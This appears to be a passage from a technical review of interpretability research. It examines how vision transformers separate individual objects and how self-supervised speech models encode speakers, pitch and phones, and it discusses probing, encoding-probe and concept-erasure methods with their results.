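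Comparing patch representations directly gave scores of only 0.55 to 0.63 across eight networks. Using attention weights gave much higher scores in most of them, including 0.795 for DINOv2 and 0.812 for MAE. The original DINO reached only 0.627, about the same as a network trained with labels. A network can thus outline objects very well but still be poor at telling them apart.

In the best heads, patches from one individual tend to take information from the same area, which the researchers call their address. It is the average position that patch i attends to:

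μᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼpⱼ

where pⱼ is the position of patch j and the weights are rescaled to leave out the summary token and any similar extras. In DINOv2, comparing addresses distinguished two body parts of one person from the same parts of two people with a score of 0.935, compared with 0.651 for the patch representations. When the researchers pasted two identical zebras into a picture and moved one, its address moved by 4.7 patches on average, while that of the other moved by about 1.

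These addresses come from the tenth of twelve layers. A head computes its queries and keys from the patch representations, so even this late in the model those representations must still contain the information that separates the zebras. Li and colleagues' probe, however, merged identical cars towards the end of a larger DINOv2. This may be because they trained it on all kinds of pairs, and category is a good clue for many of them.

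The researchers also changed the network's computation. For a patch on person A, they replaced the part of its query that selects a location with the corresponding part from a patch on person B. The share of attention on B minus the share on A rose from −0.50 to +0.22, while random changes of the same size left it at −0.49. This is better causal evidence than the shuffling experiment because the control rules out general damage as the cause. However, later heads still attended more to A, so the edit changed where one head attended, but not which person the rest of the network assigned the patch to.

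### Image statistics or training task

MAE's results are hard to reconcile with the idea that only some training tasks teach a network to tell individual objects apart. Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) report another such result in *I Walk the Line*. They drew two identical blobs close together and trained a quadratic probe to tell whether two patches belonged to the same blob. MAE scored highest of all the networks.

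| | Any two patches, accuracy in per cent (Li and colleagues) | Two identical blobs, accuracy in per cent (Tartaglini and Lepori) | Same category and matched distance, score for attention (*Objects as Addresses*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 72.6 | 50.1 | 0.5 |
| DINO | not tested | 91.2 | 0.627 |
| DINOv2 | 90.2 | 98.7 | 0.795 |
| MAE | 76.3 | 99.0 | 0.812 |
| CLIP | 82.9 | 91.3 | 0.779 |
| Trained with labels | 84.2 | 95.5 | 0.648 |

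MAE does badly only in the first column, where knowing an object's category helps with many pairs. Its patch features may not show clearly that a car's wheel and roof are both parts of a car, which would lower its score even if it separates individual objects well.

All these networks could learn from images that an outline running smoothly from one patch into the next usually belongs to a single object. When Tartaglini and Lepori rotated or shuffled the patches of each blob, which breaks the outline but keeps its pieces, MAE's accuracy fell from 99.0 to at most 87.3 per cent. Part of that drop may have occurred because the probe was not trained on broken blobs. But Tartaglini and Lepori also found attention heads, mostly in the first four layers, that attend more to a neighbouring patch if it continues the outline. Such heads appeared under every training task. Disabling five of them often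 lowered the probe's accuracy more on whole blobs than on broken ones, a result the researchers call preliminary.

Untrained networks show almost none of this. The part of the query that selects a location scored 0.52 to 0.54 on the zebra-style test in an untrained network, and 0.82 to 0.87 in DINOv2. The network therefore has to learn this from images, because its design alone is not enough. The regularities it needs, such as continuous outlines and the closeness of an object's parts, seem to be strong enough in photographs that networks trained on quite different tasks learn them.

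The training task has more influence on where the information ends up and how easy it is to read. DINO's summary token outlines objects far better than the summary token of a network trained with labels. In MAE, grouping patches by their final representations scored 0.18 for agreement with the true individual objects, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but grouping them by which patches they attend to scored 0.62. However, DINOv2 also trained on far more images than MAE, so some of the differences between them may come from the data rather than the task.

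Neither the pixels nor the training task determines how much should count as one object. Singal's probe grouped a mug's handle with its body as readily as it grouped two patches of the body. The probe was trained on outlines of whole objects, and one trained on outlines of parts might have separated the handle from the body.

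## Speaker traits and speech sounds in audio models

The same 20 milliseconds of speech can contain both a vowel and the voice that produced it. Researchers therefore can't mark off the voice in a recording the way they can outline a car in a photograph to check whether a network's features respond inside the outline. To study how a network represents speakers and speech sounds, they train classifiers on its activations, look for directions that vary with the speaker or the speech sound, or alter the activations and turn the result back into sound.

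### A network trained on spectrograms

In 2009, Lee and colleagues trained a convolutional deep belief network on unlabelled spectrograms from TIMIT, a collection of English sentences from 630 speakers. Each layer of such a network learns to model how probable its input is. The first layer assigns an energy to every combination of a spectrogram v and a set of active units h. Apart from a bias term for the input, the energy is

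E(v, h) = ½ Σ vᵢ² − Σ hₖⱼ (Wₖ · sⱼ + bₖ)

Here Wₖ is the kth filter, bₖ is its bias, and sⱼ is the stretch of the spectrogram that starts at window j. The unit hₖⱼ is 1 if filter k is on at window j and 0 otherwise. The probability of a combination is proportional to exp(−E), so it is high when the active filters match the sound. Training changes the filters to make real recordings more probable, and a penalty keeps most units off, much as in sparse coding.

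The first layer has 300 filters, each covering 70 milliseconds, roughly the length of a phone. The second layer has another 300, each covering about 240 milliseconds. Some first-layer filters look like spectrograms of particular phones. Those that respond most to "s", for example, have energy spread across the high frequencies.

To find out what the features were good for, Lee and colleagues trained classifiers on labelled TIMIT recordings.

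| Accuracy in per cent | Spectrogram | MFCCs | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker, 1 training sentence each | 46.7 | 54.4 | 74.5 | 62.8 |
| Speaker, 8 training sentences each | 90.4 | 92.0 | 97.9 | 95.2 |
| Gender, 1 training sentence each | 68.4 | 58.5 | 78.5 | 85.8 |
| Gender, 10 training sentences each | 91.3 | 89.8 | 94.7 | 96.7 |
| Phone, 100 training sentences | 36.9 | 58.3 | 53.7 | not given |
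| Phone, all 3,696 training sentences | 39.4 | 70.8 | 64.4 | not given |

The learned features were better than mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) for identifying which of 168 speakers was talking and for classifying the speaker's gender, but worse for classifying phones. Engineers designed MFCCs for recognising phones and left out most of the pitch, which helps identify the speaker. The network was not designed to favour phones in this way.

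The learned features did better than the spectrograms on every task, even though they can't contain more information than the spectrograms they come from. The network must therefore have made the information easier for a simple classifier to use. It is unclear how much of this is due to training, because Lee and colleagues gave no results for an untrained network, and random filters can do surprisingly well on images.

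The learned features' advantage over MFCCs in identifying speakers also depended on the classifier and the amount of data. With a more elaborate classifier for each feature set and one training sentence per speaker, the learned features scored 90.0 per cent and MFCCs 40.2 per cent. With eight sentences per speaker, both scored 99.7 per cent, so MFCCs contain enough information to identify these speakers.

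Features from the second layer were better than those from the first for classifying gender but worse for identifying speakers. A feature that responds the same way to most women's voices helps classify gender, but it doesn't help tell one woman from another.

### A direction that joins pitch and gender

Lee and colleagues labelled some filters "female" because they responded much more strongly to women's voices than to men's. Those filters matched the fine horizontal bands of a high-pitched voice, so "high-pitched" would have been as good a label. The same ambiguity occurs in WavLM, a newer network trained on a task similar to HuBERT's, but with other sounds mixed into some of the recordings.

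In *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features*, Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026) averaged the activations of WavLM's sixth layer over each utterance. Averaging largely cancels the differences between phones and keeps what stays constant throughout the utterance. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the averages vary most.

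On 100 hand-checked utterances from ten speakers, the first direction correlated more strongly than any other with average pitch, gender, and jitter (slight irregularity in pitch). The second direction correlated with loudness and speaking rate.

Ten speakers are too few to separate traits that tend to occur together, so the researchers also altered the activations and turned them back into sound. This method, called resynthesis, uses a vocoder, a separate network trained to produce a waveform from WavLM's activations. They shifted the activations xₜ at every moment t by the same amount:

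xₜ′ = xₜ + ασv

Here v is the direction, σ is the standard deviation of the data along it, and α sets the size of the shift. Moving along the first direction changed the average pitch of the resynthesised speech from about 100 to 300 hertz, but its loudness by only 5 decibels. The pitch levelled off beyond about four standard deviations either way. Moving along the second direction varied the loudness between 40 and 70 decibels.

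Jitter, shimmer (a similar irregularity in loudness), the first formant and the ratio of harmonics to noise did not change systematically when the researchers shifted the directions that correlated with them. The correlation with jitter may have arisen only because jitter and pitch varied together among the ten speakers. The vocoder may also be unable to reproduce fine irregularities, even if the activations contain them.

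Because the vocoder is not part of WavLM, resynthesis can show that a direction carries information about pitch, but not that WavLM's later layers use it. The vocoder also learned from ordinary speech, so it may turn unusual activations into more familiar sounds, which could explain why the pitch levels off.

The first direction may encode only pitch rather than gender, because such a direction would also have correlated with gender in these recordings and produced the same changes in pitch.

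A second paper by the same researchers, *Interpreting Content and Speaker Characteristics in Factorised Self-Supervised Subspaces* (2026), gives some evidence that the direction encodes more than pitch. It splits WavLM's activations into two parts:

X ≈ CS

Each row of C describes the sound at one moment in a way meant to be the same for every speaker, and S is a table that converts these descriptions into one speaker's activations. The researchers estimated C and S by matching moments at which different people make similar sounds. A speaker's average pitch was in S, where the direction of greatest variance again correlated with gender, while the rise and fall of pitch within an utterance was in C.

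Shifting the pitch direction in S moved average pitch between 100 and 250 hertz, and large shifts also changed the gender that the researchers heard. Shifting the pitch direction in C moved pitch between 100 and 300 hertz without changing the gender they heard. This difference suggests that the direction in S encodes more than average pitch.

It is unclear what else S encodes. Formants also differ between most men and women, but the researchers couldn't control the formants through S at all. They judged the audio by ear themselves, and a larger group of listeners might have disagreed.

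Splitting pitch between speaker and content makes sense, because the words influence it. *A Comprehensive Study of Content Representations for Speech Synthesis* (2026) tested representations from which speech recognisers had removed nearly all trace of the speaker. Speech generated from them still partly followed the original pitch contour, because the content constrains that contour.

Another way to separate gender from pitch is to look for layers that contain one but not the other. In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026) came close to finding such a layer in Gemma-4-12B, a language model that also accepts audio. Linear probes explained 93 per cent of the variation in pitch in the fourth layer but only 24 per cent in the last, where probes for gender scored 0.998 out of a possible 1.

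This suggests that the gender probe doesn't depend entirely on the information the pitch probe can extract. But the pitch probe predicted the pitch of each 40-millisecond stretch, while the gender probe used an average over the whole utterance. A rough estimate of average pitch is enough to separate most men from most women. A better test would use speakers whose pitch is unusual for their gender.

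Probes for other traits can also mislead. In *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models*, Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026) trained probes on wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM to predict gender, age, dialect and other traits. The first probes did far better on the training speakers than on new ones because they had learned which group each training speaker belonged to, rather than what the members of a group have in common.

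Herron and colleagues therefore made each probe compress the activations into five numbers and trained it so that a second classifier could not identify the speaker from those numbers. Gender was the only trait that these probes predicted almost perfectly. They barely detected ethnicity in some networks and did not detect it in others, and they did not consistently detect social background in any. Yet a probe could identify more than a thousand individual speakers almost perfectly. A network may therefore represent enough to recognise every speaker in a collection without having a general feature for the groups they belong to.

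### Where in the network the speaker is easiest to identify

Speaker identity is usually easiest to decode from the early layers. In *Where Does Timbre Hide?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on every layer of several networks to identify 20 Mandarin speakers. Accuracy peaked at 99.8 per cent in the first layer of WavLM, 99.3 per cent in the first layer of wav2vec 2.0 and 99.5 per cent in the fifth layer of HuBERT. It was still about 95 per cent in the last layer of each network.

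The test had so few speakers that it was almost too easy to show a difference. On a collection with 98 speakers, WavLM's accuracy was about 97 per cent up to the fourth layer and about 76 per cent from the ninth to the twelfth. *INSPIRE* (2026), which used larger versions of HuBERT and WavLM to search for recordings by speaker, also found the best results in the lower to middle layers.

Accuracy at identifying speakers declined much more steeply in Gemma. In Rahul and colleagues' test, it reached 99.7 per cent in the sixth of the model's 48 layers, fell to 1.6 per cent by the 24th, and was 0.4 per cent in the last, close to the 0.2 per cent expected from guessing. Phones were easiest to decode in the eleventh layer. Gemma is a language model, so this pattern may not hold for networks trained only on sound.

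*Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (Mohamed, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that accuracy in identifying the speaker rises with depth in untrained networks, perhaps because later layers average over more of the recording. In the late layers of trained wav2vec 2.0, accuracy was lower than in the untrained networks. Training therefore makes the speaker harder to identify there, as one might expect from a task in which all the wrong answers come from the same recording as the right one.

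Tanibata and colleagues found that probes could decode pitch, word stress and the boundaries between phones (individual speech sounds) from the low layers early in training. Phone identity took much longer to emerge and was clearest in higher layers.

Zhou and colleagues tested which vocal properties networks use to identify speakers, since accuracy alone doesn't show this. They separated recordings into pitch and the broad shape of the spectrum, which depends on the vocal tract, and combined one speaker's pitch with another's spectral shape. They then used two speaker-recognition networks to measure how much similarity to each original speaker remained. Keeping the spectral shape preserved 92 per cent of the similarity in one network and 79 per cent in the other. Keeping only the pitch preserved 82 and 26 per cent, respectively. Spectral shape was therefore a better guide to who was speaking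 than pitch, even though pitch may dominate the direction of greatest variance in WavLM.

Some of the information that identifies a speaker may be inaudible. Using only frequencies from 20,000 to 24,000 hertz, above the range of human hearing, a classifier picked the correct speaker out of 100 half the time. Zhou and colleagues also had 45 listeners rate how similar the voices in pairs of recordings were, from 1 to 5. Pairs from the same speaker that contained only frequencies above 8,000 hertz received an average rating of 1.24, compared with 2.29 for complete recordings of two different people. The filtered recordings sound unnatural, which may have lowered the ratings, but a feature can identify speakers without matching what people hear as a voice.

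### Adding and subtracting speech sounds

Phones have a structure that makes it possible to test more than whether a classifier can tell them apart. For [b] and [p], a speaker closes both lips. For [d] and [t], the tongue blocks the air behind the teeth. In each pair, the first sound is voiced, meaning that the vocal folds vibrate, and the second is not. If a network represents voicing as one direction, the step from [t] to [d] should match the step from [p] to [b], so that

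[b] = [d] − [t] + [p]

Suppose a network represented each sound with just two numbers, the first for voicing and the second for where the speaker blocks the air. If [d] is (1, 1), [t] is (0, 1) and [p] is (0, 0), then [d] − [t] + [p] is (1, 0), which describes [b], a voiced sound made with the lips.

Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, tested this on real activations. They took each phone's features, such as voicing and lip rounding, from a standard database and found every set of four phones that should form such an analogy. TIMIT gave 236 sets. For each set, they drew many recorded examples of the phones and compared three average cosine similarities:

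cos([b], another phone) < cos([b], [d] − [t] + [p]) < cos([b], another [b])

An analogy succeeds if the similarities are in this order and the gaps are larger than the statistical uncertainty. The sum must be more like a [b] than a randomly chosen other phone is, but it doesn't have to be as close as a second example of [b].

The networks in this test had learned only from English, so Choi and colleagues repeated it on VoxAngeles, a collection of recordings in 95 other languages. Just over two-thirds of the analogies there involved at least one phone absent from TIMIT.

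| Analogies that succeed, in per cent | English (TIMIT) | Other languages (VoxAngeles) |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 94 | 45 |
| WavLM | 92 | 93 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 61 | 39 |
| MFCCs | 19 | 19 |
| Log-mel spectrogram | 0 | 0 |
| MFCCs, with each phone cut out first | 67 | 50 |

WavLM did equally well on both collections, while HuBERT's score fell by half. WavLM's training data included spontaneous speech as well as audiobooks, which may have helped, but its training task also differed from HuBERT's. Choi and colleagues say they can't isolate the cause from their results.

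The test is lenient because it only requires the sum to be closer to [b] than a randomly chosen phone is. That phone may be a vowel or an "s", which sounds nothing like [b], while [p] already sounds much like it. Suppose the similarity to [b] is 0.2 for a random phone, 0.6 for [p] and 0.8 for another [b]. A sum with a similarity of 0.5 would pass, even though adding the voicing step to [p] made the match worse.

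The last row of the table shows another weakness. The usual procedure computes features for the whole sentence and then takes the part for the phone. When Choi and colleagues cut the phone out of the waveform first, the score for MFCCs on TIMIT rose from 19 to 67 per cent, higher than that of wav2vec 2.0. They suspect the rise comes from the change in how the program adjusts for loudness. Much of the gap between MFCCs and the networks may therefore depend on how the data are prepared.

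Choi and colleagues also tested whether the step from [p] to [b] points in the same direction as the step from [t] to [d]. The networks still did better than spectrograms and MFCCs, but they tended to score highest in middle layers rather than the last. This stricter test therefore also supports shared directions, although the best layer depends on the test.

Recognising phones with these directions is harder still, because the right phone has to match better than every other phone. Bharadwaj, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping*, estimated a direction for each phonetic feature from labelled TIMIT recordings. They measured how far WavLM's activations lay along each direction and picked the phone whose listed features matched best. When they supplied the correct boundaries between phones in VoxAngeles, the error rate was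 6.4 for phones that occur in TIMIT and 9.4 for phones that don't. This error rate counts confusing similar phones as a smaller error.

Reducing the labelled data to 18 sentences, less than a minute of speech, made little difference. When the method had to find the boundaries itself, its error rate on VoxAngeles was 24.3, close to the 22.4 of a WavLM fine-tuned on TIMIT's labels. On TIMIT itself, the fine-tuned network had a much lower error rate, 7.2 against 22.9. The directions are therefore useful well beyond the language WavLM learned from, but they don't capture everything a network can learn about English phones.

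### Turning a speech sound up and down

Choi and colleagues also used resynthesis to test whether the directions correspond to gradual changes in sound. They computed a voicing direction by subtracting the average activations for all unvoiced consonants from the average for all voiced ones. They then added varying amounts of this direction to a single consonant in a sentence and produced the sound with a vocoder. Larger positive amounts made vocal fold vibration start earlier in a resynthesised [b], eventually while the lips were still closed, and negative amounts made it start later.

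All eight phonetic features tested changed the sound as phonetics predicts. Adding lip rounding to the vowel of "tea" lowered its formants and produced a kind of vowel that English doesn't have. Directions computed from MFCCs gave little or no control, even when the researchers isolated the phones first. The vocoder still influences the results, but this comparison shows that the arithmetic doesn't work on every summary of speech.

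However, the directions are less uniform than the simple equation implies. A direction computed from one pair, such as [b] and [p], typically had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to the direction computed from all the phones. Choi and colleagues think this is because two phones often differ in several ways. The general voicing direction is an average over many such differences.

The rounding direction also depended on the dataset. In TIMIT, rounded and unrounded vowels differ mainly in the second and third formants, and the direction from TIMIT affected the first formant least. In VoxAngeles, they differ least in the third formant, and the direction from VoxAngeles affected that formant least. The directions thus reflect how the speakers in each dataset pronounce their vowels, as well as rounding in general.

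### Voices and phones at right angles

Two directions are perpendicular if their cosine similarity is zero, so moving along one doesn't change the position along the other. A set of directions spans a subspace. If the subspace for voices is perpendicular to the one for phones, removing the voice information should leave the phone information unchanged.

Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023) tested whether networks trained to predict upcoming sound encode speakers and phones along different directions, in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*. They averaged the activations for each of 40 speakers and, separately, for each of 39 phones, then ran principal component analysis on each set of averages to find speaker directions and phone directions. In their largest network, the similarity between each of the top 20 speaker directions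 and the most similar phone direction averaged 0.13, ignoring signs, and the highest was 0.26.

In a space of 512 dimensions, even random directions are nearly perpendicular, and the closest of 39 random directions would have a similarity of about 0.1. The low similarity between speaker and phone directions therefore means little without a comparison to an untrained network. Mohamed and colleagues found that the leading speaker and phone directions were closely aligned in an untrained network of the same design. They also measured how much of the variation between phones remains after removing the speaker directions. All six trained networks scored high, including WavLM, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. An untrained HuBERT also scored fairly high in its last layers, but lower than the trained networks, so the design explains part of the result.

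Liu and colleagues then removed the speaker directions from the activations. For each direction v of length 1, they replaced the activations z with

z′ = z − (z · v)v

Removing all 40 directions raised a probe's error rate at identifying the speaker from 0.45 to 82.3 per cent, while the error rate for phones rose only from 25.2 to 25.4 per cent. Some information about the speaker remained, since random guessing among 40 speakers would be wrong 97.5 per cent of the time. The speaker error rate rose to only 65.5 per cent for new speakers, whose data was not used to learn the directions.

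The separation may reflect how people produce speech. Liu and colleagues point out that the speaker and the phone vary independently, since any speaker can produce the same sounds, so they expected an efficient representation to separate the two. In *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*, Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025) found the same separation in versions of wav2vec 2.0 trained on four different languages. In all of them, the directions for phones, speakers and tones (pitch patterns that distinguish words) were largely perpendicular.

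Networks also seem to separate information about neighbouring phones. Activations at one moment contain information about the previous, current and next phones. According to *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026), these three kinds of information are in mutually perpendicular subspaces.

Gender is an exception to the separation between voices and phones. When Liu and colleagues analysed averages for every combination of speaker and phone, two of the leading directions distinguished men from women but also varied with the phone. This may be because only voiced sounds have a pitch, so a direction that tracks pitch can't be entirely separate from the phones.

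Most of the other leading directions distinguished only phones, and the thirteenth was the first to distinguish only speakers. Pitch and gender account for the most variance in WavLM's averaged utterances partly because averaging removes the much larger differences between phones.

### Habits and recording conditions

Speakers also differ in how fast they talk, which sounds they lengthen and where they pause. *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis* (Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues, 2025) looked for these habits in speaker embeddings, which summarise an utterance in one list of numbers. The networks that produce them are trained on recordings labelled by speaker, though some take WavLM's activations as input. Average pitch and several measures of voice quality were easy to predict from the embeddings, but speaking rate, the length of voiced and unvoiced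 stretches, and variation in pitch and loudness were not.

Unlabelled training can still capture speaking habits. WavLM's second direction correlated with speaking rate, but a network trained to tell speakers apart can discard anything it doesn't need for that task. A single summary of an utterance also loses the order and timing of its sounds. Carbonneau and colleagues recovered rhythm from the sequence of HuBERT's activations by grouping them into phone-like units and comparing how long each kind lasts. The average difference was 2.15 between two sets of recordings of one speaker and 18.4 between speakers who talk at nearly the same rate.

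Embeddings also contain information unrelated to the speaker. Carbonneau and colleagues divided recordings of one person into two groups and tried to tell the groups apart by their embeddings. If the embeddings reflected only the speaker, the error rate would be 50 per cent, the same as guessing. It was 50 per cent when the groups were random, but when the recordings were split by length, it fell to between 30 and 39 per cent, depending on the network. Adding moderate noise to one group lowered it to between 15 and 38 per cent. For one network, a filter that changed the balance of high and low frequencies lowered it to as little as 1 per cent, although people would still recognise the same speaker.

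Studies disagree about how much information speaker embeddings contain about recording conditions. *Residual Information in Deep Speaker Embedding Architectures* (2023) found a high correlation with recording conditions in all six kinds of embedding it tested, and *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites large effects of channel and duration on speaker recognition. However, *Probing Deep Speaker Embeddings for Speaker-related Tasks* (2022) found little information about the type of acoustic scene. These results may be compatible, since a network could respond to a particular microphone without distinguishing one type of place from another.

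The effect of recording conditions also depends on how they vary in the data. *Synthesizing Personalized Non-speech Vocalization from Discrete Speech Representations* (2022) describes a sound generator that learned a list of numbers for each speaker, starting from random values. These lists formed two groups, one for men and one for women, when the generator was trained on VCTK, whose speakers all recorded in the same kind of sound-absorbing room. They grouped roughly by recording condition when it was trained on wordless vocal sounds recorded under varied conditions.

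## Concepts that are present, prominent or used

Classifiers called probes can identify speakers from the activations in most layers of networks trained on unlabelled speech. The activations therefore contain information about the speaker, but it may explain little of their variation, and the network may not use it. In this section, a concept is present in a layer if a probe can decode it, prominent if it explains a large share of the variation in the activations, and used if altering the activations that carry it changes the network's later computations.

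Suppose a layer has two units. One tracks loudness and has a variance of 99. The other is +1 for women and −1 for men, in equal numbers, so its variance is 1. If men and women speak equally loudly, gender explains only 1 per cent of the total variance, yet a probe can read it perfectly from the second unit. Whether the network uses gender depends on the next layer. If that layer multiplies the loudness unit by 0 and the gender unit by 5, it uses gender and ignores loudness. Swapping the two weights reverses this without changing the first layer's activations.

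### What a probe's accuracy measures

A linear probe gives each class c a score

s_c = w_c · h + b_c

where h is the representation and the weights w_c and constant b_c come from training on labelled examples. The class with the highest score is the probe's answer. The network itself stays fixed. Some researchers use larger probes with a hidden layer of their own, which can also find information that no weighted sum reveals.

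A large enough probe could learn to recognise cats from raw pixels, so the more a probe can compute, the weaker its accuracy is as evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this effect. They studied ELMo, a language network, with probes that label each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe has to memorise them word by word.

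Suppose four equally common words, "dog", "cat", "runs" and "sleeps", have the correct labels noun, noun, verb, verb and the random labels noun, verb, verb, noun. If the representation is a single unit with the value +1 for nouns and −1 for verbs, a linear probe can predict all the correct labels. It can predict only half the random labels, because "dog" and "cat" have the same value, as do "runs" and "sleeps". If the representation instead has one unit for each word, a linear probe can learn either set of labels perfectly. Its perfect score on the correct labels then shows only that the representation distinguishes the words.

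On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the random labels. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, so it could have got nearly all of its accuracy by memorising words. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered the control score to 80.6 per cent and left the real score at 97.2. (Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores "selectivity", which is unrelated to a feature's selectivity for a class of inputs.)

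The control also affects comparisons between layers. The linear probe did slightly worse on ELMo's second layer, at 96.6 per cent, but its control score fell much further, to 65.2. The first layer may therefore have scored slightly higher because words are easier to identify there.

Other researchers dispute what the control measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but has one fixed label in the control task, which makes pure memorisation the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels can only come from the probe. The four-word example supports this objection, since the same kind of probe scores 50 or 100 per cent depending on the representation. A high control score may mean that the probe is memorising, but the score also depends on the representation.

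The same problem arises with voices, where Herron and colleagues' first probes memorised which group each speaker belonged to. Testing on new speakers reveals this memorisation, but neither new speakers nor random labels can rule out that a probe is detecting a correlated concept instead. For example, a probe for "female" that relies entirely on pitch will work for most new speakers and fail on random labels, as a valid probe should.

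### Rebuilding the representation from concepts

*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) uses an "encoding probe" that predicts activations from descriptions of the sound, rather than the reverse. This puts all the concepts on one scale and lets researchers measure what each adds to the others.

They took about 230,000 moments from 100 hours of audiobooks and described each one in several ways. The acoustic description has 25 measurements, including pitch, formants and some MFCCs. The phonetic description gives the probability of each phone, and another description is simply a label for the speaker. They also described the word being spoken and its place in the sentence. A linear regression then predicted the 768 activations in each layer of wav2vec 2.0 from all the descriptions together. The measure of error is the unexplained variance:

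UV = Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)² = 1 − R²

UV is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for a prediction no better than the average activation. To find what a description contributes, Shen and colleagues removed it, refitted the regression and measured the rise in UV. In a made-up example, if UV is 0.40 with everything included, 0.43 without speaker labels and 0.50 without phones, then speaker labels contribute 0.03 and phones contribute 0.10.

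An ordinary probe on the same network, using the best layer for each task, identified the speaker with 94.5 per cent balanced accuracy (which counts every class equally) and the phone with 70.3 per cent. But in every layer, removing the speaker labels raised UV less than removing either the acoustic or the phonetic description. Although speaker identity is easy to decode, it adds comparatively little to an explanation of the activations.

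Further training changed which concepts were prominent. In a version tuned with transcripts to recognise speech, speaker labels contributed even less, and phones contributed more in the upper layers. In a version tuned to identify speakers, the descriptions together explained nearly all the variance in the last four layers. Removing the speaker labels from the descriptions raised UV almost to 1 in those layers, while removing phones barely changed it. A probe could still decode phones from those layers well above the base rate, and could decode speakers from the top of the speech recogniser, so both concepts were present but hardly prominent.

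Shen and colleagues advise caution in ranking different descriptions, because a longer description can explain more. When they compressed the description of each word from 100 numbers to 25, it kept only about 57 per cent of its contribution. They consider it more reliable to compare one description across several networks. But length alone is unlikely to explain why speaker labels rank low, because the labels for about 250 speakers take up far more columns in the regression than the 25 acoustic measurements.

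Concepts can also overlap. If speaker labels and pitch both predict the effect of a low voice, removing either one leaves the other to predict it, so the regression attributes the effect to neither. The regression also misses nonlinear relationships, and other kinds of speech might give different results from audiobooks. The method is observational, as Shen and colleagues stress, so it can't show what the network does with any of these concepts.

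### Why the best layer for speakers varies

The 94.5 per cent figure comes from the last layer, whereas several other studies found speakers easiest to identify near the start of a network. The full results for wav2vec 2.0 show less of a conflict than the two peaks alone.

| Layer | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker, balanced accuracy in per cent | 43.7 | 70.4 | 45.7 | 63.6 | 77.8 | 64.3 | 94.5 |
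| Phone, balanced accuracy in per cent | 39.9 | 55.6 | 69.8 | 70.3 | 65.5 | 43.3 | 46.3 |

Here too, an early peak is followed by a dip in the middle layers, where phones are easy to decode, and then a higher peak at the end. Gubian and colleagues averaged activations over single phones and found much the same shape in the same network. Speaker accuracy was highest around layers 2 to 4, fell in layers 5 to 9 and sometimes rose again at the end. The results differ mainly in the height of the final peak.

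The amount of sound each probe receives probably explains part of the difference. Shen and colleagues gave their probe the activations for a single moment. A moment of sound reveals little about a voice, and a linear classifier identified the speaker from the acoustic measurements only 6.1 per cent of the time. Later layers can gather information from the rest of the recording, as Mohamed and colleagues suggested for untrained networks, so one moment's activations there may describe the whole voice. Averaging over an utterance also combines information from many moments, so it helps the early layers most. Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025) used such averages in *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations* and found the best speaker accuracy in layer 3 of the same network.

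This can't be the whole explanation. Chiu and colleagues also used averaging, and found the peak at layer 19 of 24 in a larger wav2vec 2.0. Mohamed and colleagues used single moments, as Shen and colleagues did, but found very poor speaker accuracy in the late layers of wav2vec 2.0.

They may have tested a different version. They call their network "base-960h", which is Shen and colleagues' name for the version tuned to recognise speech. Shen and colleagues also found that speaker accuracy falls in later layers of that version. If this is the version they tested, the loss of speaker information comes from training with transcripts and not from the unlabelled task. *Evaluating Speaker Identity Coding in Self-supervised Models and Humans* (2024) also found a late decline and attributes it to the unlabelled task, but the high final peak in Shen and colleagues' results counts against this as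 a general rule.

How researchers split the data may also matter. Shen and colleagues split their samples at random within each speaker, which could put parts of the same recording in both the training and the test set. If a late layer summarises the recording, a probe could then recognise the recording as well as the voice. Mohamed and colleagues kept each speaker's training and test utterances separate.

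### Erasing a concept

Researchers can test whether a network uses a concept by removing it from the activations and seeing whether the network gets worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, a language network trained to fill in hidden words. They trained a linear probe for a concept, removed the directions the probe relied on, trained another on what was left, and continued until no probe did appreciably better than the base rate.

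Any large edit can damage a network, so they also removed the same number of random directions. The table gives their results for a simple version of BERT's task, in which the word to be predicted is visible.

| | Grammatical relation | Part of speech | Start of a phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, per cent | 11.4 | 31.8 | 59.3 |
| Probe accuracy, per cent | 76.0 | 92.3 | 85.1 |
| Directions removed | 738 | 264 | 36 |
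| Words predicted correctly before, per cent | 94.1 | 94.1 | 94.0 |
| After removing random directions | 12.3 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| After removing the concept | 7.1 | 61.9 | 94.2 |

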